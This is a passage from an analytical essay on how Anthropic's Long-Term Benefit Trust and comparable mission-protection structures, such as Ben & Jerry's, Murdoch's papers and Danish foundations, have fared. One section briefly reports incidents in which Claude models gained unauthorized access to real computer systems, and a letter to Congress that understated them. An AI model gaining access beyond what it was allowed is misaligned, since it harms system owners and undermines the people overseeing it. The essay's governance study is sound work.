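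Employees would have a formal say in that case, which OpenAI's staff did not have in 2023. Their votes would depend almost entirely on how many shares they had pledged to charity. Employees who have given up a fortune may care more about the mission than the stock price, and could side with the trustees. But many of them chose to work for Amodei because they trusted him to pursue that mission. If enough of them supported him, the founders could replace the trustees or limit their powers, and then install directors who would bring him back.

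The founders could also sue. As large stockholders, they might have the right to enforce the trust agreement, and they could argue that the trustees had neglected the company's financial interests. The trustees would answer that their duty is to balance those interests against safety, which leaves much to their judgment. The trustees might well win, but a judge could suspend the dismissal while the case continued, and the new chief executive would have little authority in the meantime.

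Finally, the founders could leave and ask the staff to follow them, as OpenAI's staff threatened to do for Altman. No share class prevents that. Anthropic would have more money to survive it than OpenAI had, since according to thezvi it held about $131 billion in cash and short-term investments in June 2026. But the Wall Street Journal report that thezvi quotes says Anthropic also has around $450 billion in cloud computing agreements over seven to ten years, most of which it cannot cancel. A new chief executive chosen by the trustees would still have to meet those commitments if the engineers left.

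## What the Long-Term Benefit Trust has done since 2023

The trustees' most visible work is electing their own successors and a growing number of Anthropic's directors. The company announces the results. The table lists the trustees since September 2023, and then the directors they chose or may have chosen.

| Person | Role | Background | Joined | Left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neil Buddy Shah | Trustee, chair | Chief executive of the Clinton Health Access Initiative, a global health charity | September 2023 | Still serving |
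| Kanika Bahl | Trustee | Chief executive of Evidence Action, a global development charity | September 2023 | January 2026 |
| Zach Robinson | Trustee | Interim chief executive of Effective Ventures US, later head of the Centre for Effective Altruism | September 2023 | January 2026 |
| Jason Matheny | Trustee | Chief executive of RAND, a policy research organization | September 2023 | December 2023 |
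| Paul Christiano | Trustee | Alignment researcher, founder of the Alignment Research Center | September 2023 | April 2024 |
| Richard Fontaine | Trustee | Chief executive of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank | June 2025 | Still serving |
| Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar | Trustee | Former California Supreme Court justice, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace | January 2026 | August 2026 |
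| Ben Bernanke | Trustee | Former chair of the Federal Reserve, Nobel laureate in economics | July 2026 | Still serving |
| Christopher Stubbs | Trustee | Harvard astrophysicist and adviser to the US government on defense and technology | October 2026 | Still serving |
| Jay Kreps | Director | Chief executive of Confluent, a data software company | May 2024 | May 2026 |
| Reed Hastings | Director | Chairman and former chief executive of Netflix | May 2025 | Still serving |
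| Chris Liddell | Director, appointer not announced | Former finance chief of Microsoft and General Motors, deputy chief of staff in Trump's first White House | February 2026 | Still serving |
| Vas Narasimhan | Director | Physician, chief executive of the drug company Novartis | April 2026 | Still serving |

Matheny left to avoid conflicts with RAND's policy work, according to Longterm Wiki. Christiano left for a US government post in AI safety and has since joined the OpenAI Foundation's board. Going by these dates, the Trust has not had its full five members since December 2023. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, counted four members and one vacant seat after Stubbs's appointment.

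### How the trustees got their majority

Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* said in September 2023 that the trustees would elect most of the board within four years. The trustees were originally due to appoint their first director in 2023, but they did not appoint Kreps until May 2024. They appointed Hastings in May 2025, so they had then chosen two of the five directors.

When Anthropic announced the Trust's first appointment to the board, it also announced that Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy was leaving. Jaan Tallinn had supported Muehlhauser as a director because Muehlhauser shared his fears about AI. The company treated the two events as separate and said that Muehlhauser wanted to focus on his work at Open Philanthropy, according to the announcement quoted in *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*. Whatever the reason, the board lost a director who worked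 for a major funder of AI safety research just as the Trust's first appointee, a software executive, joined.

By November 2024, investors had provided or promised about $13.7 billion, well over the $6 billion that started the eight-month wait for a third seat. If the board had recognized this by then, the trustees had the right to that seat by July 2025 at the latest. But Anthropic did not announce a majority until April 14, 2026, when Narasimhan joined the board. That was well within the four-year limit but probably at least nine months after the trustees could have had their majority.

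Anthropic said that directors appointed by the Trust now made up a majority of its seven-member board, but it did not name all of them. It had said that the Trust appointed Kreps, Hastings and Narasimhan, so a majority required at least one more. Its February announcement about Liddell did not say who had appointed him. Ewan Kingston, a professor of business ethics, first assumed that Liddell was the fourth, but later thought that Anthropic was more likely counting its president, Daniela Amodei, one of the managers the trustees were supposed to oversee.

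The majority lasted 38 days, until Kreps stepped down on May 22 and left three Trust-appointed directors on a board of six. Kingston had seen no timetable for replacing him. The trustees still had the right to appoint a majority, but their three directors could not outvote the other three.

### From AI safety to government and business

The first trustees of Anthropic's Trust were less specialized than critics imply when they say it has moved from AI safety specialists to people known for government, security and business. Christiano was the only alignment researcher among them, and Kingston quotes an earlier commenter who counted two AI safety experts in all. Shah and Bahl ran health and poverty charities. Both experts had left by April 2024, more than a year before Fontaine brought national security experience, so the trustees did not replace their expertise for a long time.

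The criticism fits the later appointments better. The current trustees come from global health, national security, central banking and physics. None of the directors whom the Trust is credited with appointing had made a career in AI safety, though *Netflix chairman Reed Hastings joins board of AI giant Anthropic* (Los Angeles Times, 2025) reports that Hastings had given $50 million to a college program on AI's effects on society. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calls the Trust "a good governance body, not an AI safety body".

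Kingston, who wrote before Stubbs joined, thought the trustees covered foreign policy and economic disruption well, but not the danger of people losing control of AI. He noted that Bernanke had endorsed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book arguing that superintelligent AI would kill everyone. The endorsement suggests that Bernanke takes the danger seriously, but doesn't show that he could tell whether a particular experiment is evidence of it.

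When Cuéllar joined, Shah explained the change by saying that AI was reshaping the balance of power between nations and that the Trust needed leaders who understood this (Anthropic (2026)). Daniela Amodei similarly welcomed Bernanke for his knowledge of how economies react to disruption (Anthropic (2026)).

Another argument for choosing such people has little to do with their fields. The trustees' main job is to choose directors and judge managers, and the directors who dismissed Sam Altman failed partly because they lacked experience, not because they knew too little about AI. Bernanke led the Federal Reserve through the 2008 financial crisis, and Narasimhan has overseen the approval of more than 35 medicines in an industry where companies must prove a product is safe before selling it. People with established reputations also need Anthropic less. Alignment research is a small field, and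 its leading figures often know one another well. Christiano once shared a house with Dario Amodei, which could have made it harder for him to judge Amodei's decisions impartially.

But trustees without technical knowledge depend more on what managers tell them. In Aghion and Tirole's model, a principal who cannot judge the projects approves the one her agent prefers. The trustees could reduce this problem by hiring their own technical advisers, or by giving the vacant seat to a specialist without close ties to the founders.

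Cuéllar's departure raises a different doubt about independence. On August 4, 2026, less than seven months after he became a trustee, Anthropic hired him as its chief global affairs officer. He reports to Daniela Amodei, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic appoints Mariano-Florentino Cuellar as first global affairs chief*. Trustees hold no Anthropic equity and are paid only for their time (Stan 2026, *Anthropic adds ex-Fed chair Bernanke to its AI trust*), but a trustee who hopes for a job at the company still has a financial interest in it. Nobody has shown that Cuéllar hoped for a job there while he was a trustee, or that such a hope affected his judgment. A waiting period before trustees could join the staff would reduce this concern.

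### The pledge to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out how the company manages the risks of more capable models. In the 2023 version, Anthropic committed not to train or release models above certain levels of risk without the required protections. Exame's *'A Anthropic não é uma empresa de IA segura'* (2026) explains that this could have forced Anthropic to pause while its competitors continued. In February 2026, the company dropped its commitment to pause even if competitors did not.

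Anthropic argued that if it kept the commitment, it would fall behind other developers while doing little to reduce the overall risk. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit research group, objected in its newsletter *Also, Anthropic Removes a Core Safety Commitment* that looser commitments speed up AI development, which gives every company another reason to loosen its own.

The Trust had chosen only two or perhaps three of the six directors by the middle of that month, so its appointees could not have blocked the change by themselves. The trustees probably could have elected a third director by July 2025, and if they had, their appointees might have been a majority of the board by the time of the change. The dates don't show what the trustees thought of the new policy. They may have found Anthropic's argument convincing, or advised against the change without success.

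The current policy does give the trustees a formal say in one kind of case. *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question* (Sharma, 2026) reports that the chief executive and an official called the Responsible Scaling Officer normally decide whether a risk assessment, and the plan based on it, is adequate. But both the board and the Trust must explicitly approve the Risk Report, which sets out the assessment, if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that Anthropic adds relatively little to the risk competitors already create.

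This power could be valuable because managers need the trustees' consent before they act, and because competition was also Anthropic's reason for dropping its 2023 pledge. But its strength depends largely on who decides whether a report relies "heavily" on the comparison with competitors. Managers could avoid the requirement by giving other reasons more weight. The approval right is also part of a company policy, which is easier to rewrite than the certificate of incorporation. Anthropic has already abandoned that pledge, which was a stricter promise in the same policy.

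### The limited release of Claude Mythos Preview

The best evidence of the trustees' influence on a product concerns Claude Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking abilities. Anthropic first had models of this class in February 2026 but did not release them generally until June, by which time it had stronger safeguards against misuse. In the meantime, it offered them to a limited set of partners for defensive work. Zvi reproduces a reply to a critic in which Dario Amodei said that Anthropic had probably given up a significant part of a several-month lead by delaying the general release.

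The Financial Times reported, citing one unnamed source, that the trustees had encouraged the limited release. This is evidence that they discussed a specific model and favored caution, but it rests on that one source and doesn't show whether they changed anyone's mind. Amodei presents the delay as his company's own choice, and an ordinary company might also have hesitated to sell a tool that could help criminals break into its customers' systems.

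Directors chosen by the trustees were not yet a majority of the board when Anthropic first had these models. They became one in April, about halfway through the delay. If the trustees influenced the decision in its early stages, they did so mainly in ways that didn't require a vote, either through advice or because managers knew the trustees would soon choose most of the directors.

### The response to the breaches

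On July 30, 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real computer systems. It announced changes to its alignment and security work about a month later and planned an independent review with METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. Anthropic told Congress in a letter that the incidents were best understood as the result of a misconfiguration, not as evidence of misaligned goals in the models. It later walked back that claim, and Amodei has acknowledged that the company could have handled the letter better.

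We can only infer what part the trustees played in this response. Narasimhan and Liddell make up the safety and risk committee of Anthropic's board, according to KSL.com's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026). The Trust appointed at least one of them, and such a committee would be an obvious place to review the incidents. The Trust would deserve some credit for choosing its members if they pressed for the independent review, and would share the blame if they approved the misleading letter.

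The Trust was short of people at the time. Cuéllar left five days after the disclosure, so only three trustees remained until October, and Bernanke had joined less than a month before. Three part-time trustees can still ask managers hard questions, but they have less time than a larger group to examine three technical incidents, and none of these three was an AI specialist.

### The founders' votes

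Anthropic filed a confidential draft of the prospectus for its stock market listing in June 2026. The first draft contained no special share for the founders, according to The Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026), a lawyer's comparison of seven drafts. A later draft added the single share that gives them 50.1% of the general vote.

This decision affected the Trust more directly than any product release because it created a second center of power inside the company. It is therefore a good test of whether the trustees would defend their own position, but the drafts show only what changed, not who argued for or against it.

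The certificate required 75% board approval for changes to the Trust's rights. If that rule still applied, the new structure changed those rights, and the board still had six members, then at least five directors had to approve the structure, including at least two of the three appointed by the Trust. If Daniela Amodei was one of those three, at least one of the two outsiders would have had to vote for it.

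The trustees could have agreed without giving in. They kept their special right to elect directors, and they may have expected public shareholders to press much harder for profit than the founders would. Giving the founders a majority of the votes protects the company from that pressure. But if the trustees agreed for this reason, they were relying on the founders to stay careful, and the Trust exists partly in case the founders do not.

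### Anthropic's critics and its costly choices

On November 18, 2026, the day before the listing, the Center for AI Safety published the MisAnthropic Statement, which says "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". According to Mint, its main charge is that Anthropic uses a reputation for safety to win over investors, employees and the public while retreating from earlier commitments. The statement also criticizes Anthropic for racing to build AI that can improve itself, even though the company warns that such AI could escape human control.

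Oliver Hart, whose theory of control rights provides the best economic case for later control, signed the statement, as did the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Other signatories include Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of the rival company xAI, and Guillaume Verdon, who wants AI development to go faster. Because these people have such different aims, the charge is unlikely to reflect only one group's interests, but they may have signed for different reasons. Exame points out that the statement is an accusation about the company's conduct, not a technical test of its models.

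Anthropic's best answer is that it has repeatedly given up money for safety. In his reply to Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, Amodei listed costly choices from the past year besides the Mythos delay:

- Anthropic supported SB 53, a California law on AI safety, and argued for a stronger version.
- It blocks so many biology questions, to prevent the development of weapons, that competitors use its strictness to sell their own models.
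- It refuses to sell to companies under Chinese control and supports limits on chip exports, which some of its business partners oppose.
- In February 2026 it risked the company's future in its public dispute with the Pentagon over military uses.

Amodei also cited his own call for the government to have the power to block model releases. Zvi agrees that many of these choices were expensive, but thinks that other considerations forced Anthropic to make several of them. He calls the company "frustrating" because it combines such choices with deeply disappointing ones. Calvin's list of disappointing choices included the weaker scaling policy, a draft federal law that would have overridden much of the states' regulation, and heavy spending on using AI to speed up AI research. Amodei accepted that Anthropic had handled the draft law badly, but defended the new scaling policy, saying the company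 needed flexibility.

The Mythos delay is the only one of these choices that the trustees reportedly encouraged. In 2025 Cuéllar co-led a study that informed SB 53, but that was before he joined the Trust. Kahn notes that the fund to which Anthropic has pledged 5% of its shares is separate from the Trust. The founders had warned about dangerous AI for years, so they might have made the other choices with an ordinary board too. Amodei explains those choices as part of a long-held strategy of raising standards by competing at the front of the industry.

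His list is therefore much better evidence that the founders will accept some losses for safety than that the Trust makes them do so. The trustees caused a safety choice only if the managers intended to do something riskier and the trustees, or the prospect of their disapproval, changed the result. The critics' list has a similar weakness as evidence against the Trust, because trustees who could have stopped the new scaling policy may have agreed with it.

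At the listing, Amodei promised to pace the training and release of AI systems, "taking as long as is necessary" to be confident that they are safe and will stay under human control. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup* (2026) contrasted this promise with METR's finding that Anthropic is developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier. According to Zvi, the company told investors in its prospectus that it would not slow down on its own. The trustees' influence would be easiest to see if Anthropic's managers wanted to release a model to keep up with a competitor, the trustees thought Amodei's promise required a delay, and the model stayed unreleased.

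### Three years without open conflict

The trustees and Anthropic's managers have had no known public dispute comparable to the one at OpenAI. This could be because the Trust works well, and managers consult the trustees early and drop plans they expect the trustees to reject. There would also be no dispute if the Trust had no real influence, because managers would do as they liked and the trustees would approve it or say nothing.

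Suppose, for illustration, that a Trust that quietly restrains managers has a 10% chance of a public dispute with them within three years, and a Trust without influence has a 2% chance. After three years without a dispute, a reader who had considered the two equally likely would lower the probability that the Trust restrains managers from 50% to about 48% (0.90 ÷ (0.90 + 0.98)), so the absence of a dispute is almost no evidence either way.

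The departing trustees' statements are not much more helpful. Bahl said she had been impressed by how serious Anthropic's leaders were, and Robinson said their commitment to safety had lasted as the company grew. Both trustees had seen discussions that outsiders could not, and both had other jobs to return to. But Anthropic published their remarks in an announcement that also thanked them for their service, and people seldom use such announcements to describe arguments they lost.

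Outsiders can learn more from how the trustees use their power to appoint. Filling a seat need not cause conflict, so even a Trust that prefers to work quietly has little reason to leave one empty. The probable delay in getting a majority and the missing trustees are therefore some evidence that the Trust is not a vigorous check. Part of the explanation could be that suitable people are hard to find, since they need good judgment and no financial stake in a company that many experts work for or invest in. Anthropic's board took a year to find the first five trustees.

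Since October 2026 outsiders have also been able to read the trust agreement, which Anthropic filed with its prospectus. According to Sharma, shareholders other than the founders must hold at least 10% of the relevant votes for at least a year to enforce it, so few could use a lawsuit to find out what the trustees had done. The public can learn about private advice, and plans that managers abandoned because of it, only if someone who was present talks about them. The trustees could give outsiders better evidence without revealing trade secrets, for example by publishing how often a Risk Report needed their approval, how often they refused, and whether Anthropic changed its plans as a result.

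## How similar arrangements have fared outside AI

Four AI bargains are too few to estimate a success rate. Even if all four had clearly failed, that would happen about 41% of the time if one in five such arrangements worked (0.8⁴), and about 6% of the time if half of them did. Other industries have longer experience with two similar arrangements. In one, a buyer promises the company it takes over an independent board, as Google did with DeepMind. In the other, a foundation or trust holds enough votes to choose a company's directors, as OpenAI's nonprofit does. These older cases show where such promises tend to fail, but they can't be used to estimate a success rate either, because the best known are mostly those that ended in a fight, and a buyer who kept its word would rarely make the news.

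### The board Unilever promised Ben & Jerry's

The ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's had campaigned for political causes since its early years. In April 2000 it agreed to sell itself to Unilever, a consumer goods company, for $326 million. Just Food reported that an independent board would lead its social mission and protect its brand's integrity. Unilever's chief counsel at the time, Ronald Soiefer, said the board would never go away and that "It isn't like Unilever can run out the clock," according to Ben & Jerry's Foundation's *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion to Dismiss* (2026), a brief that the ice cream maker's charity and independent directors filed against Unilever.

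Co-founder Ben Cohen gave a court the text of the Ben & Jerry's merger agreement in *Ben and Jerrys v. Conopco Declaration of Ben Cohen With Exhibits* (2022). Under the agreement, seven of the 11 directors were independent and chose their own successors, while Unilever appointed one director. The board had "primary responsibility" for the social mission. It could also stop the chief executive from launching a product, changing a recipe, approving an advertisement or licensing the trademark if a majority reasonably judged that this would damage the brand's essential character. Unilever could remove an independent director only if most of the independent directors asked it to in writing.

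Open Philanthropy's single seat on OpenAI's board carried no comparable powers. Unilever still hired, paid and dismissed the chief executive, after consulting a committee of the board, and made the final decision on the annual business plan. The chief executive therefore had to satisfy both a board that protected the mission and an owner that could fire him.

Food Online (2000) reported that two directors could sue Unilever, at Unilever's expense, if it broke the agreement. They could sue over only some of the promises.

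| Promise | Who could enforce it, according to the agreement |
|---|---|
| Independent directors choose their successors, and Unilever cannot remove them on its own | Directors in office just before the breach, and nominees whom Unilever refused to appoint |
| Employee benefits, a living wage, no large job cuts for two years, five years in Vermont, a $5 million fund for small suppliers | Two named individuals acting together, with Unilever paying their reasonable legal fees |
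| A single gift of at least $5 million to the foundation | The foundation |
| The board's authority over the social mission and the brand, and yearly charitable payments | Nobody outside the companies that signed |

Ben & Jerry's and subsidiaries of Unilever signed the agreement, so after the sale Unilever owned every company that could enforce the terms in the last row. DeepMind's reported contract with Google may have had the same flaw. The parties to the Ben & Jerry's agreement could also amend it, and they needed an outsider's signature only to change promises that an outsider could enforce.

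For two decades this hardly mattered. According to the brief, the directors prevented the closure of a factory in Vermont, resisted cheaper ingredients and banned genetically modified ones. The first major dispute began in 2021, when Ben & Jerry's decided to stop selling ice cream in the Israeli-occupied West Bank. Unilever later sold the brand's rights in the region without the independent directors' consent, and they sued in July 2022. A judge declined to block the sale, and the two sides settled that December. Unilever did not have to undo the sale, but it promised to respect the board's authority, give $5 million to human rights groups and pay $2 million a year for at least ten years to support Palestinian almond farmers.

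The directors sued again in November 2024, accusing Unilever of blocking statements about the war in Gaza and about Donald Trump, and of forcing out a chief executive who had cooperated with the board. Their brief alleges that a senior Unilever executive told him, "You need to fix your board." According to Claims Journal's *Judge Narrows Ben & Jerry's Lawsuit Accusing Unilever of Silencing Social Activism* (2026), Unilever denied censoring Ben & Jerry's and said the chief executive had resigned voluntarily. No court has decided which account is right, but the agreement left the chief executive exposed to this kind of pressure.

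In December 2025, Unilever split off its ice cream business as a separate company, Magnum, which took over Ben & Jerry's. Within days, Magnum introduced new rules on who could serve as a director, including a nine-year limit that counted past service. Bloomberg Law's *Ben & Jerry’s Independent Directors Edged Out in Magnum Feud* (2026) reported in January that six of the eight board members had gone, three of them because of the limit. The merger agreement set one-year terms but didn't limit how many a director could serve. The directors argued that disqualifying a sitting director amounts to removing them, which Magnum could not do without a written request. Marrow's *Ben & Jerry’s Foundation joins lawsuit challenging The Magnum Ice Cream Company* quotes Magnum calling its changes "wholly aligned with the merger agreement". It also reports that Ben & Jerry's charitable foundation joined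 a lawsuit against Magnum after Magnum stopped funding it, though Magnum said it was committed to continuing the funding.

On August 21, 2026, Judge P. Kevin Castel dismissed seven of the ten claims and part of an eighth. DairyReporter's *Judge dismisses most of Ben & Jerry’s claims against Unilever* (2026) quotes his ruling that the board's powers "do not include the right to sue on behalf of Ben & Jerry's". The directors had argued that this reading would make their authority illusory because it would leave Unilever to police itself. Castel accepted that the board's authority and the limits on its power to sue were "in tension", but he applied the limits. The former directors may still challenge the new eligibility rules, and a claim for missed payments survives.

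Days later, Ben & Jerry's named three new directors and said it intended to replace its foundation. *Ben & Jerry's legacy hits bumpy patch with latest turn in corporate saga* (Wells-Spackman, 2026) reports that Cohen called the appointments improper, while a company spokesperson said they followed the merger agreement. By late October the board again had five independent members, according to Reuters' *Les fondateurs de Ben & Jerry's envisageraient une opération*. The founders were exploring a plan to separate the company from Magnum and give its employees shares, but Magnum said Ben & Jerry's was not for sale. Cohen said he could only try to increase the public pressure on Magnum to give the company up.

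Daily Journal's *When 'mission protection' meets M&A reality* (2026) reports that corporate lawyers now ask whether the structure was ever built to last. The structure survived about 21 years without a major public fight, longer than any AI company has existed. For most of that time, the social mission probably helped sell ice cream. When the mission became expensive, the owner could outlast the directors because it controlled the chief executive, the money and the company in whose name the directors wanted to sue.

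### Murdoch's promises to newspaper readers

Rupert Murdoch made similar promises when he bought The Times and The Sunday Times of London in 1981. The British government allowed the purchase without a monopolies commission inquiry, on conditions meant to protect the papers' independence. Murdoch could not appoint or dismiss an editor without the approval of independent directors, and the editors decided what to print. Breaking the conditions was a criminal offence, a much stronger penalty than any in the AI bargains.

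About a year later, Murdoch asked the editor of The Times, Harold Evans, to resign. Evans could have refused and made Murdoch seek the independent directors' approval to dismiss him. He held out for several days, but his staff had split and he could not edit the paper against its owner for long, so he resigned, and the directors never voted on his dismissal. In his memoir *Good Times, Bad Times* (1983), Evans described the guarantees as worthless. He had a personal grievance, but the events support his main point.

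The directors used their power in 2013, when they withheld approval of the editor Murdoch's company had chosen for The Times. He ran the paper as acting editor for months until they confirmed him. Their veto caused embarrassment and delay but did not change who edited the paper. In 2022, at the company's request, the government released it from the 1981 undertakings.

When Murdoch's News Corporation bought Dow Jones, the publisher of The Wall Street Journal, for about $5 billion in 2007, the family that controlled Dow Jones also asked for protection. The two sides agreed that a committee of five outsiders would have to approve the hiring or removal of the top editors. Four months after the deal closed, the Journal's managing editor, Marcus Brauchli, resigned under pressure. The committee learned of his resignation only after he had agreed to go. It complained that News Corporation should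 have told it earlier, but it did not try to reverse the departure and soon approved Murdoch's candidate as his successor.

In both cases the outsiders could veto the editor's dismissal, but the editor resigned, so the veto did not apply. A rule protecting an AI company's head of safety from dismissal could fail in the same way. Managers who control that person's budget, staff and access to information can make the job impossible, then offer a generous payment for leaving. For the outsiders to prevent this, the head of safety would have to report the pressure to them before agreeing to leave, and stay in an unpleasant job while they decided.

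### Companies that foundations own

Northern Europe has many companies in which a foundation controls most of the votes. Such owners are called industrial foundations in Denmark, where they control the brewer Carlsberg, the shipping group Maersk and the drug company Novo Nordisk. A founder who gives shares to the foundation cannot take them back. The foundation's board chooses its own successors or follows rules in its charter for choosing them, and a state authority supervises the foundation.

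Thomsen and Rose (2004), in *Foundation Ownership and Financial Performance*, compared companies on the Copenhagen stock exchange and found that those owned by foundations did no worse than the others. Economists might expect them to do badly, because nobody on the foundation's board gets rich if the company does well. Thomsen, Poulsen, Børsting and colleagues (2018), in *Industrial Foundations as Long-Term Owners*, found that foundation-owned companies replaced their managers less often, borrowed less and survived longer than other companies. Supporters of the model often quote a figure from the Danish research that about 60% of foundation-owned companies survive for 40 years, against about 10% of others.

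These results answer one common objection to OpenAI's and Anthropic's structures by showing that a company can give control to people without a financial stake and still compete. But the survival gap may be due in large part to selection, since founders seldom create a foundation to own a business that is about to fail. Suppose, for illustration, that strong companies have a 65% chance of lasting 40 years and ordinary ones a 5% chance, whoever owns them. If 90% of foundation-owned companies were strong to begin with, but only 8% of other companies were, then 59% of the first group would survive and 10% of the second. Selection alone could therefore produce a gap as large as the observed one. Researchers can compare companies of similar size, age and industry, but they cannot observe everything a founder knew about the business.

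Many Danish foundations exist partly to keep the company alive and independent, so a company that lasts has done what its foundation wanted. The survival and profit figures do not measure whether the foundation would make the company give up a profitable product for the sake of outsiders, which is what a supporter of later control wants to know.

In *The Governance of Foundation-Owned Firms*, Hansmann and Thomsen (2021) studied more than 100 Danish companies owned by foundations and found that companies performed better when their foundation's leadership was more separate from their managers. The study measured financial performance, and well-run companies may simply have well-organized foundations. Still, the finding gives some support to critics who object that almost all of the OpenAI Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board.

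### Novo Nordisk and Hershey

In the autumn of 2025 the Novo Nordisk Foundation openly used its votes to change the board of Novo Nordisk, the maker of the weight-loss drug Wegovy. The foundation held about 28% of the company's shares but controlled about 77% of the votes. The share price had fallen by more than half since mid-2024 as the company's American rival Eli Lilly overtook it, and the foundation thought the board had been slow to respond. It wanted to replace many of the directors, while the chair, Helge Lund, wanted a smaller change. When they could not agree, Lund and the six other independent directors announced on October 21 that they would leave. On November 14 the shareholders elected the foundation's candidates. Lars Rebien Sørensen, who chaired the foundation and had once run the company, also became chair of the company's board.

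This took less than four weeks, and the result held. OpenAI's directors had equally secure legal authority in 2023, but their decision lasted only five days. The outcomes differed partly because a drug company keeps its patents, factories and licenses when people leave. The foundation was also pushing the company to compete harder, so investors and staff had much less to fear than they would from a board that might cost them money. Its success shows that a majority of votes is enough to replace a board quickly, but provides little evidence about what happens when the majority holder asks for less profit. Sørensen's double role also reduced the separation between foundation and company that Hansmann and Thomsen had found in better-performing companies.

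The Hershey Trust, which supports a school for disadvantaged children in Pennsylvania, had a financial reason to give up control of the chocolate maker Hershey. In 2002 the trust held about 77% of the company's votes, and more than half of its wealth was in Hershey stock, so the trustees decided to sell control and invest the money more widely. After the news came out in July, residents of the company's home town, employees and former pupils protested, fearing for local jobs. The state's attorney general, Mike Fisher, who was running for governor, asked a court to intervene. On September 4 a judge temporarily barred the sale, and on September 17 the trustees voted 10 to 7 to turn down a $12.5 billion offer from the chewing gum maker Wrigley.

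An official who owned no shares helped to stop a very profitable sale in under two months. In this case, the danger to the arrangement came from the holder itself, which wanted to give up its control. California and Delaware guard against the same danger by requiring advance notice from the OpenAI Foundation.

The outcome was not clearly good for the children the trust was meant to serve. *Agency Costs, Charitable Trusts, and Corporate Control* (Klick and Sitkoff 2008) estimates from Hershey's share price movements that blocking the sale destroyed about $2.7 billion of shareholders' wealth, including about $850 million that the trust could have spent on children. Fisher protected the jobs of people who could vote for him. An enforcer who answers to voters is likely to act when they can see and feel the harm, as they could in Hershey, but they may not see a dangerous result inside an AI laboratory.

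### How far these lessons carry over to AI

Holders who could choose a majority of the directors did better than those with a veto or a defined area of authority. In the takeover cases, the buyers kept control of the chief executive and the budget, and they had the means to wait. By this measure, the OpenAI Foundation has the stronger kind of right. Anthropic's Trust falls in between, since it can fill only three of the seven board seats on its own. But votes give less control over an AI company than over a drug company, as OpenAI's directors found when Microsoft offered to hire the company's staff.

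It also helps a holder to have its own money and staff. The Novo Nordisk Foundation has a large investment portfolio besides its stake in the company, and professional staff to manage it. Ben & Jerry's Foundation had, by its own account, received more than $68 million from Unilever over 24 years, and it was very vulnerable when the payments stopped. The OpenAI Foundation is rich, but like the Hershey Trust in 2002, it has most of its wealth in the company it oversees. Anthropic's trustees avoid that conflict of interest, but they would need a guaranteed budget for independent experts before they could challenge the managers on technical questions.

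An outside enforcer made the clearest difference at Hershey, and Ben & Jerry's directors suffered most from not having one. Outside enforcement is better suited to a sale or a change in voting rights, which needs documents and leaves time to object, than to a decision to train or release a model, because an official may not hear of it beforehand. It was also not enough at The Times, where the government could enforce the conditions from the beginning but did not rescue Evans, and ended the conditions 41 years later. Anthropic's Trust depends mainly on the company and its stockholders for enforcement.

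None of these holders tried to stop a profitable product that might kill vast numbers of people. Such a threat could lead governments to intervene and staff to oppose their managers, which would help the holder. But the profits at stake in AI are far larger, so investors would have more reason to resist. The ice cream and newspaper cases cannot show which effect would be stronger.

Slow courts would be a bigger problem in AI than in the takeover cases. The second Ben & Jerry's lawsuit took 21 months to reach a ruling on which claims could go forward, and AI companies release several generations of models in that time. Delay is also less harmful when a court can repair the damage. Judge Castel could still find the eligibility rules unlawful, and Magnum could then reinstate the directors and let them publish the statements they wanted. But no court could undo the release of a model that people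 had already copied and used to cause a catastrophe.
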